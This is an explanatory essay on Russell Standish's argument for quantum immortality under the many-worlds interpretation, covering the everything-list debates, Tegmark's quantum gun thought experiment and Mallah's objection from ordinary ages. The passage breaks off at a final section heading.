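# Russell Standish on quantum immortality and personal survival in many worlds

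## What is quantum immortality, and how did Standish come to it?

Quantum immortality is the claim that nobody ever experiences their own death because, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, they always survive in some branch of reality. The claim is only about first-person experience, since onlookers still see people die at the usual rate.

Russell Standish, an Australian computational scientist, defends the claim in chapter 8 of his book *Theory of Nothing* (2006) and in years of debate on the everything-list, an email group. He calls it the quantum theory of immortality, or QTI. It is controversial even among physicists and philosophers who accept many worlds.

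### The cat's point of view

The many-worlds interpretation is an answer to a puzzle that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger illustrated in 1935 with an imaginary cat. The cat is sealed in a box with a flask of poison and a little radioactive material, and a detector breaks the flask if an atom decays. The chance of a decay within an hour is one half. Quantum mechanics describes everything in the box with a wave function, which assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each possible outcome. The wave function changes according to the Schrödinger equation, and by the end of the hour it is a superposition, or combination, of two outcomes, one in which the atom has decayed and the cat is dead, and one in which the atom is intact and the cat is alive. But a scientist who opens the box finds the cat either dead or alive.

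The traditional remedy, the Copenhagen interpretation, adds a second rule that the wave function "collapses" at random to a single outcome when observed. In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping that rule, so that the equation applies to the scientist as well as the cat. Opening the box then leaves one scientist looking at a live cat and another at a dead one, each in a separate branch. Both outcomes happen, so nothing about reality as a whole is random. This is much of the proposal's appeal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, the existence of the other worlds makes it possible to remove both randomness and action at a distance from physics.

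The two scientists never meet because of decoherence. The air, the light and the walls of the box pick up traces of which outcome occurred, after which the two parts of the wave function no longer detectably affect each other. Everett's methods anticipated this explanation, according to Scientific American's *The Many Worlds of Hugh Everett*, but physicists are still far from agreeing on many worlds itself.

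Now suppose the scientist repeats the experiment every hour for ten hours, with a fresh atom each time. The scientist survives in every branch, including those where the cat dies, and should expect a 1 in 1,024 chance (one half to the tenth power) of finding the cat alive at the end.

The cat's position differs from the scientist's because the cat can't observe its own death in any branch. Every cat still able to notice anything remembers ten atoms that failed to decay. If the cat could reason about quantum mechanics, and if it counted only futures it would be there to experience, it would be certain of surviving all ten hours. The scientist and the cat can agree on the wave function and still expect different things, because the scientist's experience continues after either result and the cat's continues only if the atom doesn't decay. Critics dispute the condition that the cat should count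 only futures it survives. They argue that the cat shouldn't necessarily expect to live just because no cat will ever see itself dead.

### A near miss, and some predecessors

Standish accepted the many-worlds interpretation in the early 1990s. By his own account, he narrowly missed a car while cycling in 1995. If many worlds is true, the car must have hit him in other branches. Any version of him that was killed outright could not think about it afterward, so the one who did had to be a survivor. It is easy to extend this reasoning to every later accident.

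He then learned that others had described the idea before him. The British physicist Euan Squires did so in 1986. The roboticist Hans Moravec published it independently in 1987, as did Bruno Marchal, later a regular contributor to the everything-list, in 1988. Standish also reports that the nuclear physicist Edward Teller used the idea as a reductio ad absurdum, on the grounds that many worlds should be rejected if it implies that nobody experiences death. Anyone who finds that conclusion incredible can likewise accept the reasoning and reject many worlds.

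The version that most later writers discuss comes from the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who replaced the cat with a physicist. His "quantum gun" measures the spin of a particle each time someone pulls the trigger. It fires a bullet if the result is "down" and only clicks if the result is "up". The physicist first aims it at a sandbag, has an assistant pull the trigger ten times, and hears a random mixture of bangs and clicks. Then she puts her head in front of the barrel, and the assistant pulls the trigger ten more times. If the wave function collapses, she should expect to hear perhaps a click or two and then nothing. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, Tegmark argued, she should expect ten clicks. After hearing them, she can reject the collapse interpretations with about 99.9% confidence, because the chance of ten clicks in a single world is 1 in 1,024.

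However, she can't convince anyone else. In almost every branch, the assistant sees that he has killed his boss. In the rare branch where she survives unhurt, he sees only a very lucky run, which he would have thought equally unlikely on any interpretation of quantum mechanics. Philosophers still disagree about whether even she learns anything. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* separates what an experimenter should expect before the trial from whether survival afterwards can count as evidence for many worlds, and argues that supporters of Everett who reject quantum immortality face unwelcome consequences in each case.

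Everett's own view is uncertain. One biographer, Eugene Shikhovtsev, reports that Everett "firmly believed that his many-worlds theory guaranteed him immortality", because at each branching his consciousness would follow a path that does not lead to death. Another, Peter Byrne, reports that Everett talked in private about playing Russian roulette for high stakes and surviving in the winning branch. But Byrne doubts that Everett believed in quantum immortality, since the only sure result is that most of one's copies die. Everett left nothing in writing on the subject, so the evidence is second-hand.

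### The everything-list

Standish worked out his position on a mailing list that Wei Dai, a cryptographic engineer, started on 15 January 1998 to discuss "the idea that all possible universes exist". Dai had met the idea in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* and then in papers by Tegmark and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, as he explained in a later message that Wojcik, another member, quoted in reply. In Dai (1998), *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, he asked how an observer should estimate which universe they are in if every possible one exists, and why the future seems more random than the past. He recommended reading Tegmark, Schmidhuber and a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the Doomsday argument, an estimate of how long humanity is likely to last based on one's own place in the sequence of all human births. The list's members therefore treated "who and when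 am I?" as a question about probability from the start, and nearly all their later disagreement about immortality takes that form.

In the post *Re: Recent paper on MWI*, Mallah describes the group more bluntly as "arguments about the idea that all mathematical structures exist". The arguments have gone on for a long time, and in January 2026 the group's Google page, *Everything List*, showed 5,812 conversations, with new ones arriving daily.

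Immortality came up within the first year, when James Higgo posted a research proposal in November 1998 titled *Quantum Theory of Immortality*, a name Standish would adopt. Higgo was a Londoner whose website on the subject Standish credits among his predecessors. Higgo (1998) wanted to extend Tegmark's result from the laboratory to ordinary life, and he looked for a natural quantum gun inside the brain. The physicist Henry Stapp had calculated that a calcium ion crossing a nerve ending spreads out, in about 200 microseconds, over a distance comparable to its own size, so whether it triggers the release of a neurotransmitter could differ from branch to branch. Higgo imagined a motorcyclist whose decision to overtake on a dangerous road depends on one such ion, with an even chance either way, where overtaking would be fatal. He concluded that onlookers in half of the universes see an accident,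 while the motorcyclist always finds that he has chosen to stay alive.

The overtaking example is weaker than the quantum gun because the rider is conscious for some seconds before the collision, so he does find out that he has made the fatal choice. Tegmark's experimenter never hears the bang because the bullet kills her before she can become aware of the result. Higgo acknowledged this difference, calling the extension from the quantum gun to every life-or-death situation the most tentative of his premises. Most of the later debate is about whether that extension can be justified.

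The first objection arrived the same day. Jacques Mallah, who became the idea's most persistent critic on the list, replied that some copies of a person survive, but the total amount of that person falls by exactly the factor ordinarily called the chance of survival. Mallah compared this to killing 50 out of 100 copies of someone, arguing that the person has a 50% chance of being killed. The programmer Hal Finney disagreed, arguing in *Re: Quantum Theory of Immortality* (1998) that the answer depends on whether the 100 copies are identical, because a person with 50 identical copies left is still alive.

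Standish was posting to the list by early 1999, when he directed the High Performance Computing Support Unit at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. The stated aim of his book, which came seven years later, is to draw together the ideas developed on the list. The chapter on immortality is one application of those ideas, so it uses vocabulary that newcomers have to learn first.

### The concepts the argument needs

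An **observer moment** is the smallest unit of conscious experience, which Standish defines by what the observer knows. A cyclist who sees a car swerving towards him is in one observer moment, and when he realises that it has missed, he is in another. If an atom decays unnoticed on the far side of town, reality divides into branches, but his observer moment is the same because what he knows hasn't changed. On how long a moment lasts, Standish (1999) guessed in *Re: Miscellaneous ideas, for what they're worth* that human consciousness samples reality about ten times a second. In the same post he pictured each consciousness following its own track through the branches, and wrote that two observers who disagree about the result of a measurement are in different histories from then on.

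A **successor** is an observer moment that can continue a given one. When the cyclist sees the car coming, the successors include one in which he finds it missed him and one in which he finds it has broken his leg, but none in which he experiences being dead. Standish's argument rests on the conjecture that every observer moment has at least one successor or, in the list's phrase, that there are no cul-de-sacs.

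**Measure** is the weight given to a set of branches or observer moments, and it becomes a probability when the total is scaled to 1. A correspondent had asked Standish whether an event with odds of 2 to 1 splits the universe into three, two of them identical. Standish preferred to say that it produces two universes, one with twice the measure of the other, which gives scaled measures of 2/3 and 1/3. He agreed that counting three universes is equivalent when the number of outcomes is finite. But measure also works when the outcomes can't be counted, as when a measurement of an electron's position can give any value along a continuous range. Standish thought the confusion on the list was instead about what a measure of *consciousness* could mean.

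The **Born rule** connects measure to quantum mechanics by setting the probability of an outcome equal to the square of the size of its amplitude. In the 2-to-1 case, the amplitudes are about 0.82 and 0.58, and their squares are 2/3 and 1/3. Experiments confirm the rule to great precision. But on many worlds every outcome occurs, so we need to explain why an observer should expect the outcomes in those proportions.

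**Functionalism** is the view that a mind depends only on how its parts function, whatever they are made of. If a surgeon replaced one of a patient's neurons with a chip that responded to every signal just as the neuron had, a functionalist would expect the patient to notice nothing, even if the surgeon went on to replace them all. It follows that a good enough copy has the same mind as the original. The argument for quantum immortality needs this because a survivor in some branch is *me* only if being me does not depend on a particular lump of matter or on a soul that follows just one branch.

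The **TIME postulate** is Standish's assumption that an observer experiences observer moments one after another, as a listener hears the notes of a tune. Someone could instead hold that all observer moments simply exist, like the notes printed on a score, and that each moment contains the impression of moving through them. In that case there may be no good answer to the question "what will I experience next?", which is the question the cat answers when it expects to survive.

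Under Bostrom's **self-sampling assumption**, one should reason as if one were picked at random from all the observers in some suitable group, called the reference class. Suppose two patients wake in identical windowless rooms. They know that one of them will be awake for one hour and the other for nine, but not which is which, and they cannot tell how long they have been awake. Each patient is one of two observers, so a patient following this rule puts the chance of being the nine-hour patient at 50%. Under the **strong self-sampling assumption**, one should instead reason as if one's present moment were picked at random from all the observer moments in the reference class. Nine of the ten waking hours belong to the nine-hour patient, so the chance becomes 90%.

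The strong form is the one that causes trouble for immortality, because someone who lives forever has far more moments at enormous ages than at forty. Members of the list disagreed about whether each moment should be drawn from all moments (the absolute self-sampling assumption, ASSA) or only from the successors of the previous one (the relative self-sampling assumption, RSSA). Standish favored the relative version.

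Standish places quantum immortality in a wider setting he calls the Plenitude, the collection of all possible descriptions, each an endless string of symbols. An observer in the Plenitude finds the many worlds of quantum mechanics. An observer moment can therefore have successors wherever in the Plenitude a suitable description exists, which allows more continuations than quantum branching alone would.

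## Why does Standish think that experience never ends?

The reasoning about the near miss with a car covers a single accident. To get from there to experience that never ends, Standish needs five premises:

1. Whatever danger a person faces, some branch contains a survivor.
2. A survivor whose mind works as a continuation of the person's mind is that person (functionalism).
3. Experience passes from each observer moment to one of its successors (the TIME postulate).
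4. Nobody can experience annihilation, so a person can only find themselves in a branch with a survivor.
5. Every conscious state has at least one successor (the no cul-de-sac conjecture).

If all five hold, every experience has another after it, and nobody reaches a last one.

Even Standish's main critic, Mallah (2009), accepts in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* that there is always a survivor somewhere, because people have some small chance of surviving any danger and so "in a sense all threats are quantum threats". *Forever and Again* (Turchin, 2018) treats quantum immortality as a special case of "multiverse immortality", which doesn't need quantum branches, only a very large universe and a theory of personal identity that lets a copy count as the person.

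Functionalism is such a theory, and Mallah accepts it too. He thinks that someone who vanished while a copy appeared elsewhere would have nothing to fear. But he and Standish disagree about what follows. When Mallah's paper came out, Standish (2009), in *KevinTryon: Jacques Mallah*, called it disappointing, and a long exchange began on the list. One contributor, Stathis Papaioannou, imagined two computers running the same minute of conscious experience in parallel from 5:00 to 5:01. An operator then switches both off, carries the saved data to a third computer and runs the next minute there. Papaioannou argued that the observer at 5:00 should be certain of experiencing that next minute. Mallah answered that it depends on how one defines a person. One could say that both streams continue on the third computer or, if the data came from only one of them, that only that stream continues.

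The TIME postulate links separate moments into a life. In August 1999 Standish wrote that each observer moment connects to a range of future ones, presumably infinite. Higgo believed that moments are not really connected. Standish agreed that the collection of everything exists outside time, but he found it hard to conceive of a conscious being without time, and he reported that Higgo had conceded the point. Christopher Maloney, another member, suggested that "some sort of identity function" relates certain moments to others. Mallah could find no such function. The closest he recognised was a long computation that produces several moments, and in that case every copy is equally related to the original.

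The premise that nobody experiences annihilation is true, but nobody experiences dreamless sleep either, and people still fall asleep. The premise implies only that *if* a person has a next experience, a survivor will be having it. It doesn't guarantee that there will be a next experience. In the 2009 exchange, Jesse Mazer thought the dispute might come down to whether a mind always experiences a next moment as long as a suitable brain state exists somewhere, or whether its flow of experience might just end.

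*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* divides supporters of many worlds into immortalists, such as Tegmark, and mortalists, including the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace. Mortalists think that a person facing the quantum gun is in much the same position as someone in a single universe governed by chance.

Someone could agree with the immortalists about the quantum gun and still expect to die one day. Even if a cyclist who sees a car coming survives in some branch, a cyclist who has already been hit and has a few conscious seconds left may not. Only the no cul-de-sac conjecture guarantees that he does. It is the premise most open to doubt, because the claim that experience never ends depends on it and the other four premises give no reason to believe it.

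### Why immortality is "more of a sentence than a gift"

Suppose an illness kills the patient in 90% of branches, leaves them disabled in 9% and returns them to health in 1%. The patient can't experience the fatal branches, so Standish drops them and scales up the rest until they total one:

chance of an outcome = measure of that outcome ÷ total measure of the outcomes the patient survives

The branches in which the patient survives have a total probability of 10%. The patient should therefore expect disability with 90% probability and health with 10% probability. The doctor, who will be there whatever the outcome, still expects a 90% chance that the patient will die.

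Standish thought in 1999 that the relative self-sampling assumption most likely takes its weights from the same measure as many-worlds quantum mechanics. He was wary of counting distinct conscious states instead, because their number grows exponentially with time.

Rescaling removes death and keeps the other outcomes in the same proportions. The patient's chances of full health and of disability both rise tenfold, so disability is still nine times as likely as full health. If the disability is permanent and the patient faces three such illnesses, the chance of coming through all of them in good health is 1 in 1,000. This is why Standish calls immortality "more of a sentence than a gift". A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *the map of quantum big world immortality* reasoned the same way about walking under a bus, saying that far more branches contain a badly injured survivor than an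 unhurt one.

Mallah accepts the division as a way for survivors to calculate the odds afterwards, but he denies that it makes up for the measure lost in the branches where the person dies.

### Can a conscious state be a dead end?

Some people recover from illnesses with a 1% recovery rate, but it is less obvious that anyone, in any branch, could live past 500. If the human body has a maximum possible lifespan, then a person about to reach it is in a cul-de-sac.

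In Standish's argument, a high death rate isn't enough to end experience. Suppose that half of all people over 110 die each year. The share of 110-year-olds who reach 200 is then one half to the ninetieth power, or about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. Standish only needs that share to be more than zero. But if physics rules out a conscious human body at 200, the share is exactly zero and can't be scaled up.

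However, Standish's argument doesn't require the original body to last. If functionalism is true, a mind can continue in repaired or replaced parts, or without a body. Standish listed uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, among the things that might follow a long life.

The harder cases are conscious states just before certain death. A person may be aware for a few seconds after an injury that no human body can survive, too soon for any medical treatment to arrive. Standish replies that one can always imagine a rescue, however far-fetched.

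Many worlds alone does not guarantee that every rescue we can imagine happens in some branch. The Schrödinger equation gives some amplitude to many absurd outcomes, but not to everything people can describe. For example, no branch of an isolated system gains electric charge from nowhere. People who imagine a rescue usually skip the physics that would have to produce it. Another reader of *the map of quantum big world immortality* asked whether some survivals might be mathematically impossible and not just extremely unlikely.

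Standish could give a better reply. He defines an observer moment by what the observer knows, and people in their last seconds know very little about their surroundings. They don't know where every atom is, or whether the injury is part of a vivid dream. The same observer moment can therefore occur in many surroundings, and it is a dead end only if all of them are fatal. In the Plenitude, where every possible description exists, some of those surroundings will include a rescue.

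This makes the conjecture much more plausible, but it requires a larger assumption. Someone who accepts many worlds but doubts the Plenitude has no reason to think the required surroundings exist. The argument also relies on resemblance alone to connect the doomed person to the rescued one, since they may have no shared physical history. Mallah objects that most advocates treat the existence of any mind resembling a later version of one's own as a guaranteed escape from death, even without a causal link, although nobody has a definition of personal identity that would support this.

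### The conjecture in modal logic

Marchal has tried to approach the conjecture through modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Let □p mean that a statement p is true in every successor of the present state, and let ◇p mean that p is true in at least one successor. The no cul-de-sac conjecture then becomes a short formula:

□p → ◇p

The formula means that if p holds in all successors of a state, it holds in at least one. For example, if p is "the patient is awake" and the patient is awake in both of a state's two successors, then the patient is awake in at least one of them, so the formula holds.

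At a dead end, meaning a state with no successors, □p is true by default because there is no successor in which the patient is asleep. But ◇p is false, because it requires a successor. The formula therefore fails at dead ends and nowhere else. Assuming that it holds at every state means assuming that there are no dead ends, so writing the conjecture this way doesn't prove it.

Marchal hoped to derive the formula from the more basic logic of what an ideal machine can prove about itself. In that logic □p means "the machine can prove p". But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent machine able to do ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A proof of □p → ◇p would amount to a proof of consistency, so the formula is not a theorem of the plain logic of provability. In the standard finite models of that logic, every path eventually reaches a dead end.

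Marchal also uses a stronger condition, that p is provable *and* consistent, or □p ∧ ◇p. A statement and its negation can't both meet this condition, so the corresponding formula does hold. But it also holds at dead ends, which have no successors. No statement meets the condition there, so a rule beginning "if p meets the condition" is never broken. The stronger logic is therefore compatible with states that have no successors. Showing that human observer moments are never dead ends would take a further argument, and Standish concedes that Marchal's logics have not proved the conjecture.

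### Fading away

Tegmark doesn't believe in quantum immortality. He thinks the quantum gun works only because it forces an abrupt change, while ordinary dying goes through many stages of decreasing self-awareness. He expects his brain cells to die gradually until the end is an anticlimax, "sort of like when an amoeba croaks". Mallah quotes the remark from Tegmark's website, and by January 1999 Marchal and others on the everything-list were posting in a thread called *Amoeba croaks*.

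Mallah told Tegmark that the amoeba did not support his argument. Even if it disappeared completely, or were somebody else, the fully conscious copies in other branches would be unaffected. If the immortality argument works for sudden death, a slow death in one branch can't refute it. The physicist Chad Orzel accepted the multiverse for the sake of argument and came to a similar conclusion. In *You Will Never Die*, Orzel (2011) wrote that a fading Tegmark is just what he would expect to see in the branch where he himself is immortal. Everyone else declines in that branch, while a chain of quantum coincidences keeps Orzel alive.

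Both are right that alert branches exist, but Standish's rescaling gives little reason to expect to be in one. A slightly confused moment is a valid successor to a clear one, so it stays in the calculation. Suppose a patient goes through ten stages of dementia, and at each stage 90% of the surviving measure goes to a dimmer state and 10% stays as it was. The patient's chance of never fading is then 1 in 10 billion. Under Standish's own rules, people should normally expect to fade, and the remaining question is what happens at the end of the fading.

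Standish suggests that a person with dementia could return to the state of a newborn. As the dementia advances, the person knows less and less. A mind that has lost nearly everything might share an observer moment with a newborn, and that moment has many successors. Experience would then continue into another childhood.

In 2009 Standish said that the amoeba remark was a discussion of what quantum immortality might mean, not really an argument against it. He thought the theory predicts a "good innings" for everyone, after which almost anything might follow, including senility, an afterlife or rebirth into a different consciousness. Mallah replied that Tegmark had written of a "final death" and was plainly arguing against immortality. Mallah is right about what Tegmark meant, but Standish can still fit gradual decline into his own theory.

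The newborn suggestion has its own problems. Quentin Anciaux, who also defends relative sampling, said in the same exchange that he equates personal identity with memories. By that standard the child is somebody else, and the patient has died. The suggestion also poses a difficulty for functionalism, which identifies minds by how they work. A newborn's brain and a brain in the last stage of dementia may contain equally little knowledge, but they work very differently, and only the newborn's is ready to learn a language.

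### One track or many?

Another way to resist the argument is to deny that people ever branch. Standish attributes this "single-track" view to David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and prominent supporter of many worlds. On this view, there were many cyclists all along, each in a separate history, and their histories were exactly alike until the car swerved. If the car kills one of them, his experience ends, even though another cyclist with the same past rides on.

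An early argument from the list suggests that identical people are hard to count as separate. Finney imagined a conscious program running in lockstep on 100 computers, with wires joining the matching points of their circuits. Wired this way, they are really one computer with many redundant parts. He then imagined replacing the wires with variable resistors and slowly turning up the resistance until the machines were electrically separate. Finney thought it unreasonable to suppose that one consciousness becomes 100 at some particular resistance. If he is right, there is no fact about which of the identical cyclists a given cyclist is before the car swerves. After it swerves, though, the cyclists differ, and the thought experiment doesn't show whether the one who is hit continues as the one who isn't.

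In his own reply, which concerns recordings, Standish denies that a single track through the branches could be conscious by itself, although in 1999 he had pictured each consciousness following its own track. He relies on two arguments from the late 1980s, one by Marchal and one by the philosopher Tim Maudlin.

Maudlin described a machine that goes through the same motions as a computer during one particular calculation, but can't do anything else. He then added equipment that would take over if the input were different. Because the machine can now respond to other inputs, it counts as performing the computation rather than replaying a recording of it. But the input never changes, so the extra equipment never moves. If consciousness is a kind of computation, then whether the machine is conscious seems to depend on parts that do nothing. In Marchal's version, the question is whether playing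 back a film of a computer's activity could produce the original experience.

Standish concludes that a recording isn't conscious, because a conscious system must be able to respond to events that could have happened but didn't. He treats a single track through the branches as a recording, since it is a fixed sequence of states. In many worlds, the things that could have happened do happen in other branches. He therefore holds that consciousness depends on many branches together. If so, it need not stop when the brain dies in one of them.

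Others draw different lessons from the same thought experiments. Maudlin took his own as a problem for the theory that consciousness is computation. Marchal said in 2009 that he had first presented his reasoning as a paradox, to show that simple versions of mechanism and materialism are hard to reconcile. Mallah called Marchal's reasoning unconvincing.

A supporter of the single-track view can also deny that a living brain in one branch is like a recording. A thermostat is able to switch the heating off because of how its parts are connected, even if the room never gets warm enough for it to do so. Likewise, the cyclist's brain would have responded differently to a different car because of how its neurons are connected in that one branch. To refute the single-track view, Standish would have to show that such abilities depend on what actually happens in other branches.

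## If experience never ends, why is none of us extremely old?

Mallah's main argument against quantum immortality is that it would make ordinary ages extraordinarily rare. If everyone's life continues without end in some branch, each person spends about a century at ordinary ages and an unlimited time beyond them, so most observer moments belong to the very old. Being 40 is much easier to explain if experience ends at about the usual time.

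The puzzle is why the person doing the reasoning isn't 300 years old. The lack of other 300-year-olds is no evidence against Standish's theory, because onlookers would still see people die at the usual rate if it were true.

### Mallah's argument in numbers

Mallah argued briefly in April 1999 that if many worlds made the average observer immortal, our own ordinary ages would disprove many worlds. Tegmark accepts that immortality would make our ordinary ages surprising. In the message with the amoeba remark, he wrote that if the reasoning for immortality were flawless, he should expect to be "the oldest guy on the planet".

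In his 2009 paper, Mallah recast the argument in Bayesian terms, which means comparing how probable an observation is on each hypothesis. He multiplies the number of minds at each age by the time they are conscious, and uses the result as the measure of that age:

chance of finding oneself at an ordinary age = measure of ordinary ages ÷ measure of all ages

The chance of finding yourself at an ordinary age is 1 if nobody lives past the normal span, and 0 if there is an infinite afterlife with infinitely more measure than normal life. We do find ourselves at ordinary ages, so Mallah concludes that there is no such afterlife.

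Being under 100 is considerable evidence against a very long life, even a finite one. Suppose that measure is equal at every age up to 1,000. A random moment then has a 10% chance of falling before age 100. Someone under 100 who started with even odds between this long life and one that ends by 100 should now put the chance of the long life at 1 in 11. The chance of being under 100 is 1% with a span of 10,000 years and 0.01% with a span of a million years, and it falls towards zero as the span grows.

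An obvious reply is that immortals must also be 40 at some point, and those who apply Mallah's reasoning at that age will wrongly conclude that they are mortal. Mallah agrees, but compares them to someone who picks a real number at random between 0 and 10 and gets exactly π. That outcome has probability zero, even though π is as likely as any other number in the range. He argues that a method with no chance of failure in this sense is "far more reliable than any of our theories of physics".

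### A tail that never reaches zero

All of these examples keep measure level for the whole span. On many worlds, though, the branches in which a given person is alive lose total measure as more and more of that person's copies die. A better model might be one in which measure is flat to age 80 and then halves every year. The years after 80 add

∫₀^∞ 2^(−t) dt = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44

years' worth of measure, for a total of 81.44. The chance of being over 80 is therefore 1.44 ÷ 81.44, or about 1.8%, and the chance of being over 100 is about 1 in 59 million. Yet measure doesn't reach zero at any age, so the chain of experience never ends. Somebody who is 40 has no reason to doubt this model, because it makes an ordinary age almost certain.

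Mallah allows for such a tail. His argument only requires that the measure in the tail be finite compared with the measure in a normal lifetime. But he says the tail "certainly is not immortality in any meaningful sense", because the chance of being older than a given age approaches zero as that age rises. He told Quentin Anciaux in 2009 that the tail deserved no more attention than the branches in which Anciaux is king of the demons.

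This concedes more than Mallah suggests. The no cul-de-sac conjecture requires only that measure never reach zero, so it could be true even if everyone is an ordinary age. His remaining objection is that a person who loses nearly all their measure has for practical purposes died, but that doesn't depend on how old anyone is now.

In the exchange that Standish started in 2009, list member George Levy doubted that measure declines at all. He suggested that it might rise with entropy, since the number of states a person can reach keeps growing. Mallah answered that if high-entropy branches had extra weight, unstable nuclei would decay faster than the Born rule predicts, but measured half-lives agree with the rule. Levy's suggestion wouldn't have helped the immortalists anyway, because it gives even more measure to old age.

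### Absolute and relative sampling

Standish's defense is that Mallah draws from the wrong collection of moments. Under the absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA), one treats the present observer moment as a random draw from all of them:

chance of being in moment A = measure of A ÷ measure of all observer moments

Under the relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA), one makes a draw of that kind only once, for the moment of birth. After that, the only candidates are the successors of the present moment:

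chance that B follows A = measure of B ÷ measure of all A's successors

Under the relative rule, there is nothing odd about being 40. Anyone who reaches 400 has to be 40 first. Mortals and immortals both pass through 40, so being that age doesn't help a person tell which they are.

Stathis Papaioannou illustrated the point in 2009 by supposing that he had done something extremely risky as a child and survived. Most copies of him would have died, so his childhood moments would have far more measure than his adult ones. But he still couldn't jump back into his childhood, because his next moment has to include a memory of his present one.

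Mallah, Saibal Mitra and Hal Finney took the absolute side, and Standish, Marchal and Papaioannou took the relative side. In a message that Standish quoted in July 2000, Mallah described the two camps as "the ASSA (correct) and RSSA (idiotic)". Mitra objected that he had woken from a nice dream, although on Standish's theory the version of him in the dream should have had an infinite life expectancy. Papaioannou replied that if Mitra remembers the dream, the dreamer still exists.

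Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, used a thought experiment to explain why he had moved away from Finney's position. A mad scientist uploads a prisoner's mind to a computer and will support the prisoner's family if the prisoner guesses correctly whether a ten-sided die has landed on 0. If it has, the scientist makes 90 extra copies of the prisoner before asking. Across the ten possible results there are 100 prisoners, and the die shows 0 for 91 of them, so ASSA gives a 91% chance of a 0. Dai would still answer "no", because that answer supports the family in nine universes out of ten. He concluded that people should weigh the outcomes they care about and don't need to consider the probability of their own moment.

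That is a good reason not to base decisions on ASSA, but the age argument isn't about a decision. Finney pointed out that if the copies lived on for a few days and grew apart, it would be compelling to think that one was in the group of 91, even if one still answered "no" for the family's sake. The age argument depends only on a probability of that kind. In the same thread, Marchal wrote that RSSA formally implies immortality and ASSA does not.

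### Did Standish's position move?

In August 1999 Standish called ASSA and RSSA "contradictory positions" with different predictions about quantum immortality. Mallah regarded ASSA as a tautology and RSSA as an error. He also said RSSA keeps a person's measure constant over time, which makes the expected age infinite.

Standish was more conciliatory in July 2000, after looking through Bostrom's thesis on observation selection effects. He described both rules as versions of the strong self-sampling assumption with different reference classes. For ASSA he took the class to be all the moments of one individual from birth, which is narrower than the usual definition. For RSSA it was the moments that come immediately after a given one. He thought such different classes would naturally suit different questions, and that arguments start when people pose the questions badly. He wrote that ASSA uses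 the wrong class for a person's expected age, because age is a relevant variable and ASSA treats all the moments of a lifetime as equivalent, but that it could be the right one for other questions. In a reply to Mallah headed "Re: tautology", Standish similarly wrote "There's no conflict here", saying that ASSA can't be used to predict which histories observers will see and that RSSA can.

His reason for excluding age is weak. To learn anything from being 40, one has to compare 40 with the other ages one might have been. If the reference class contains only moments that match one's own in age, one's age can't be evidence about anything, including immortality.

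Another remark in the July 2000 message causes Standish more trouble. He wrote that one can calculate a moment's absolute measure by combining the relative values along the history that leads to it from birth, but he didn't specify whether he meant the values before or after his rescaling. In the example of the illness that kills the patient in 90% of branches, rescaling brings the chances of the surviving outcomes back up to 100%. Combining the rescaled values would therefore give the patient as much measure after the illness as before it. If this happened at every danger, measure would stay flat forever. That would give the infinite expected age Mallah complained of, and his argument is strongest in this case. Combining the values from before the rescaling would instead leave the patient with a tenth of the measure, and the result would resemble the shrinking tail.

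Mallah thinks constant measure would also make a typical observer a brain unlike ours that formed by chance shortly after the Big Bang, rather than a product of evolution. On many worlds, any arrangement of particles has some tiny amplitude at that time, including a working human brain. If a person's measure can't change once it is above zero, the brains that formed by chance then keep their initial share, and brains unlike ours vastly outnumbered brains like ours. Anciaux objected that this assumes an absolute measure, which he considered nonsense. Mallah answered that he was trying to state RSSA precisely enough to see what follows from it. Standish could reply that under his rule there is a fresh draw at each birth, so a baby born today doesn't inherit its measure from a chance brain near the Big Bang. But this reply doesn't address the constant measure after birth, which comes from his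 own rescaling.

By June 2005 Standish was again calling the two principles incompatible. Jesse Mazer had proposed keeping both, and compared observer moments to tanks that constantly pump water into one another. The amount of water in a tank represents a moment's absolute probability, and the rates at which it pumps into other tanks represent the chances of what comes next. If every tank receives as much as it sends out, the levels never change, and the two kinds of probability are consistent. Standish agreed that both measures can exist at once, but he thought one had to choose between the principles, because a self-sampling principle is an instruction to reason as though one's own moment came from a particular measure.

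Standish rejected absolute sampling for questions about age in 1999, 2000, 2005 and 2009, but his account of how the two rules are related changed. He first held that they contradict each other, then that they apply to different questions, and finally that they are incompatible after all. The distinction between measures and principles was an improvement, because it explains how the two rules can agree in their arithmetic but conflict as guides to reasoning.

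In 2007, Youness Ayaita doubted that the relative and absolute self-sampling assumptions (RSSA and ASSA) differ in kind. Ayaita rejected the picture of a self that jumps from one moment to the next and thought that the measure depends on the question. For "What will I experience next?", the candidates are the moments in which one remembers asking it, which gives something like RSSA. A person who wakes with no memory after an accident and asks "Who am I?" has a different set of candidates. If there is no restriction, weighing every moment equally gives ASSA.

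This is close to what Standish thought in 2000, and it works when the two camps are asking different questions. But both camps also ask whether being 40 is evidence against endless life, and they disagree. Being 40 is evidence if the candidates include moments at every age, but not if they include only moments with the same 40 years of memories. Ayaita's approach doesn't settle which candidates to include.

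### Endless life without old age

Mazer's water tanks suggest another answer. If experience never ends and yet most moments belong to people who remember only a few decades, old minds must somehow turn back into young ones. Mazer called this "immortality with amnesia". As people approach death, their experience might become simpler, then grow more complex again as that of a different person with no memory of the old life. Standish's suggestion that a mind in the last stage of dementia could continue as a newborn would have the same effect. Everyone would seem to be under 100 however long the chain of lives was, so our apparent ages would not be evidence against endless experience.

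Mazer was trying to reconcile the argument for quantum immortality with the Doomsday argument applied to a single life, both of which seemed plausible. If a 40-year-old's present moment is a random point in their life, there is a 95% chance that they are past the first twentieth of it and so will live less than 800 years in total. In 2007 Mazer offered a more elaborate reconciliation. Perhaps uploaded minds of the far future can merge only if one relives the other's whole history from the beginning, without access to its own memories. Some people who believe they are 40 would then be very old minds partway through reliving another mind's history.

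By Anciaux's standard of shared memories, though, these proposals save endless experience at the expense of the person.

### Is it a mystery that anyone is an adult?

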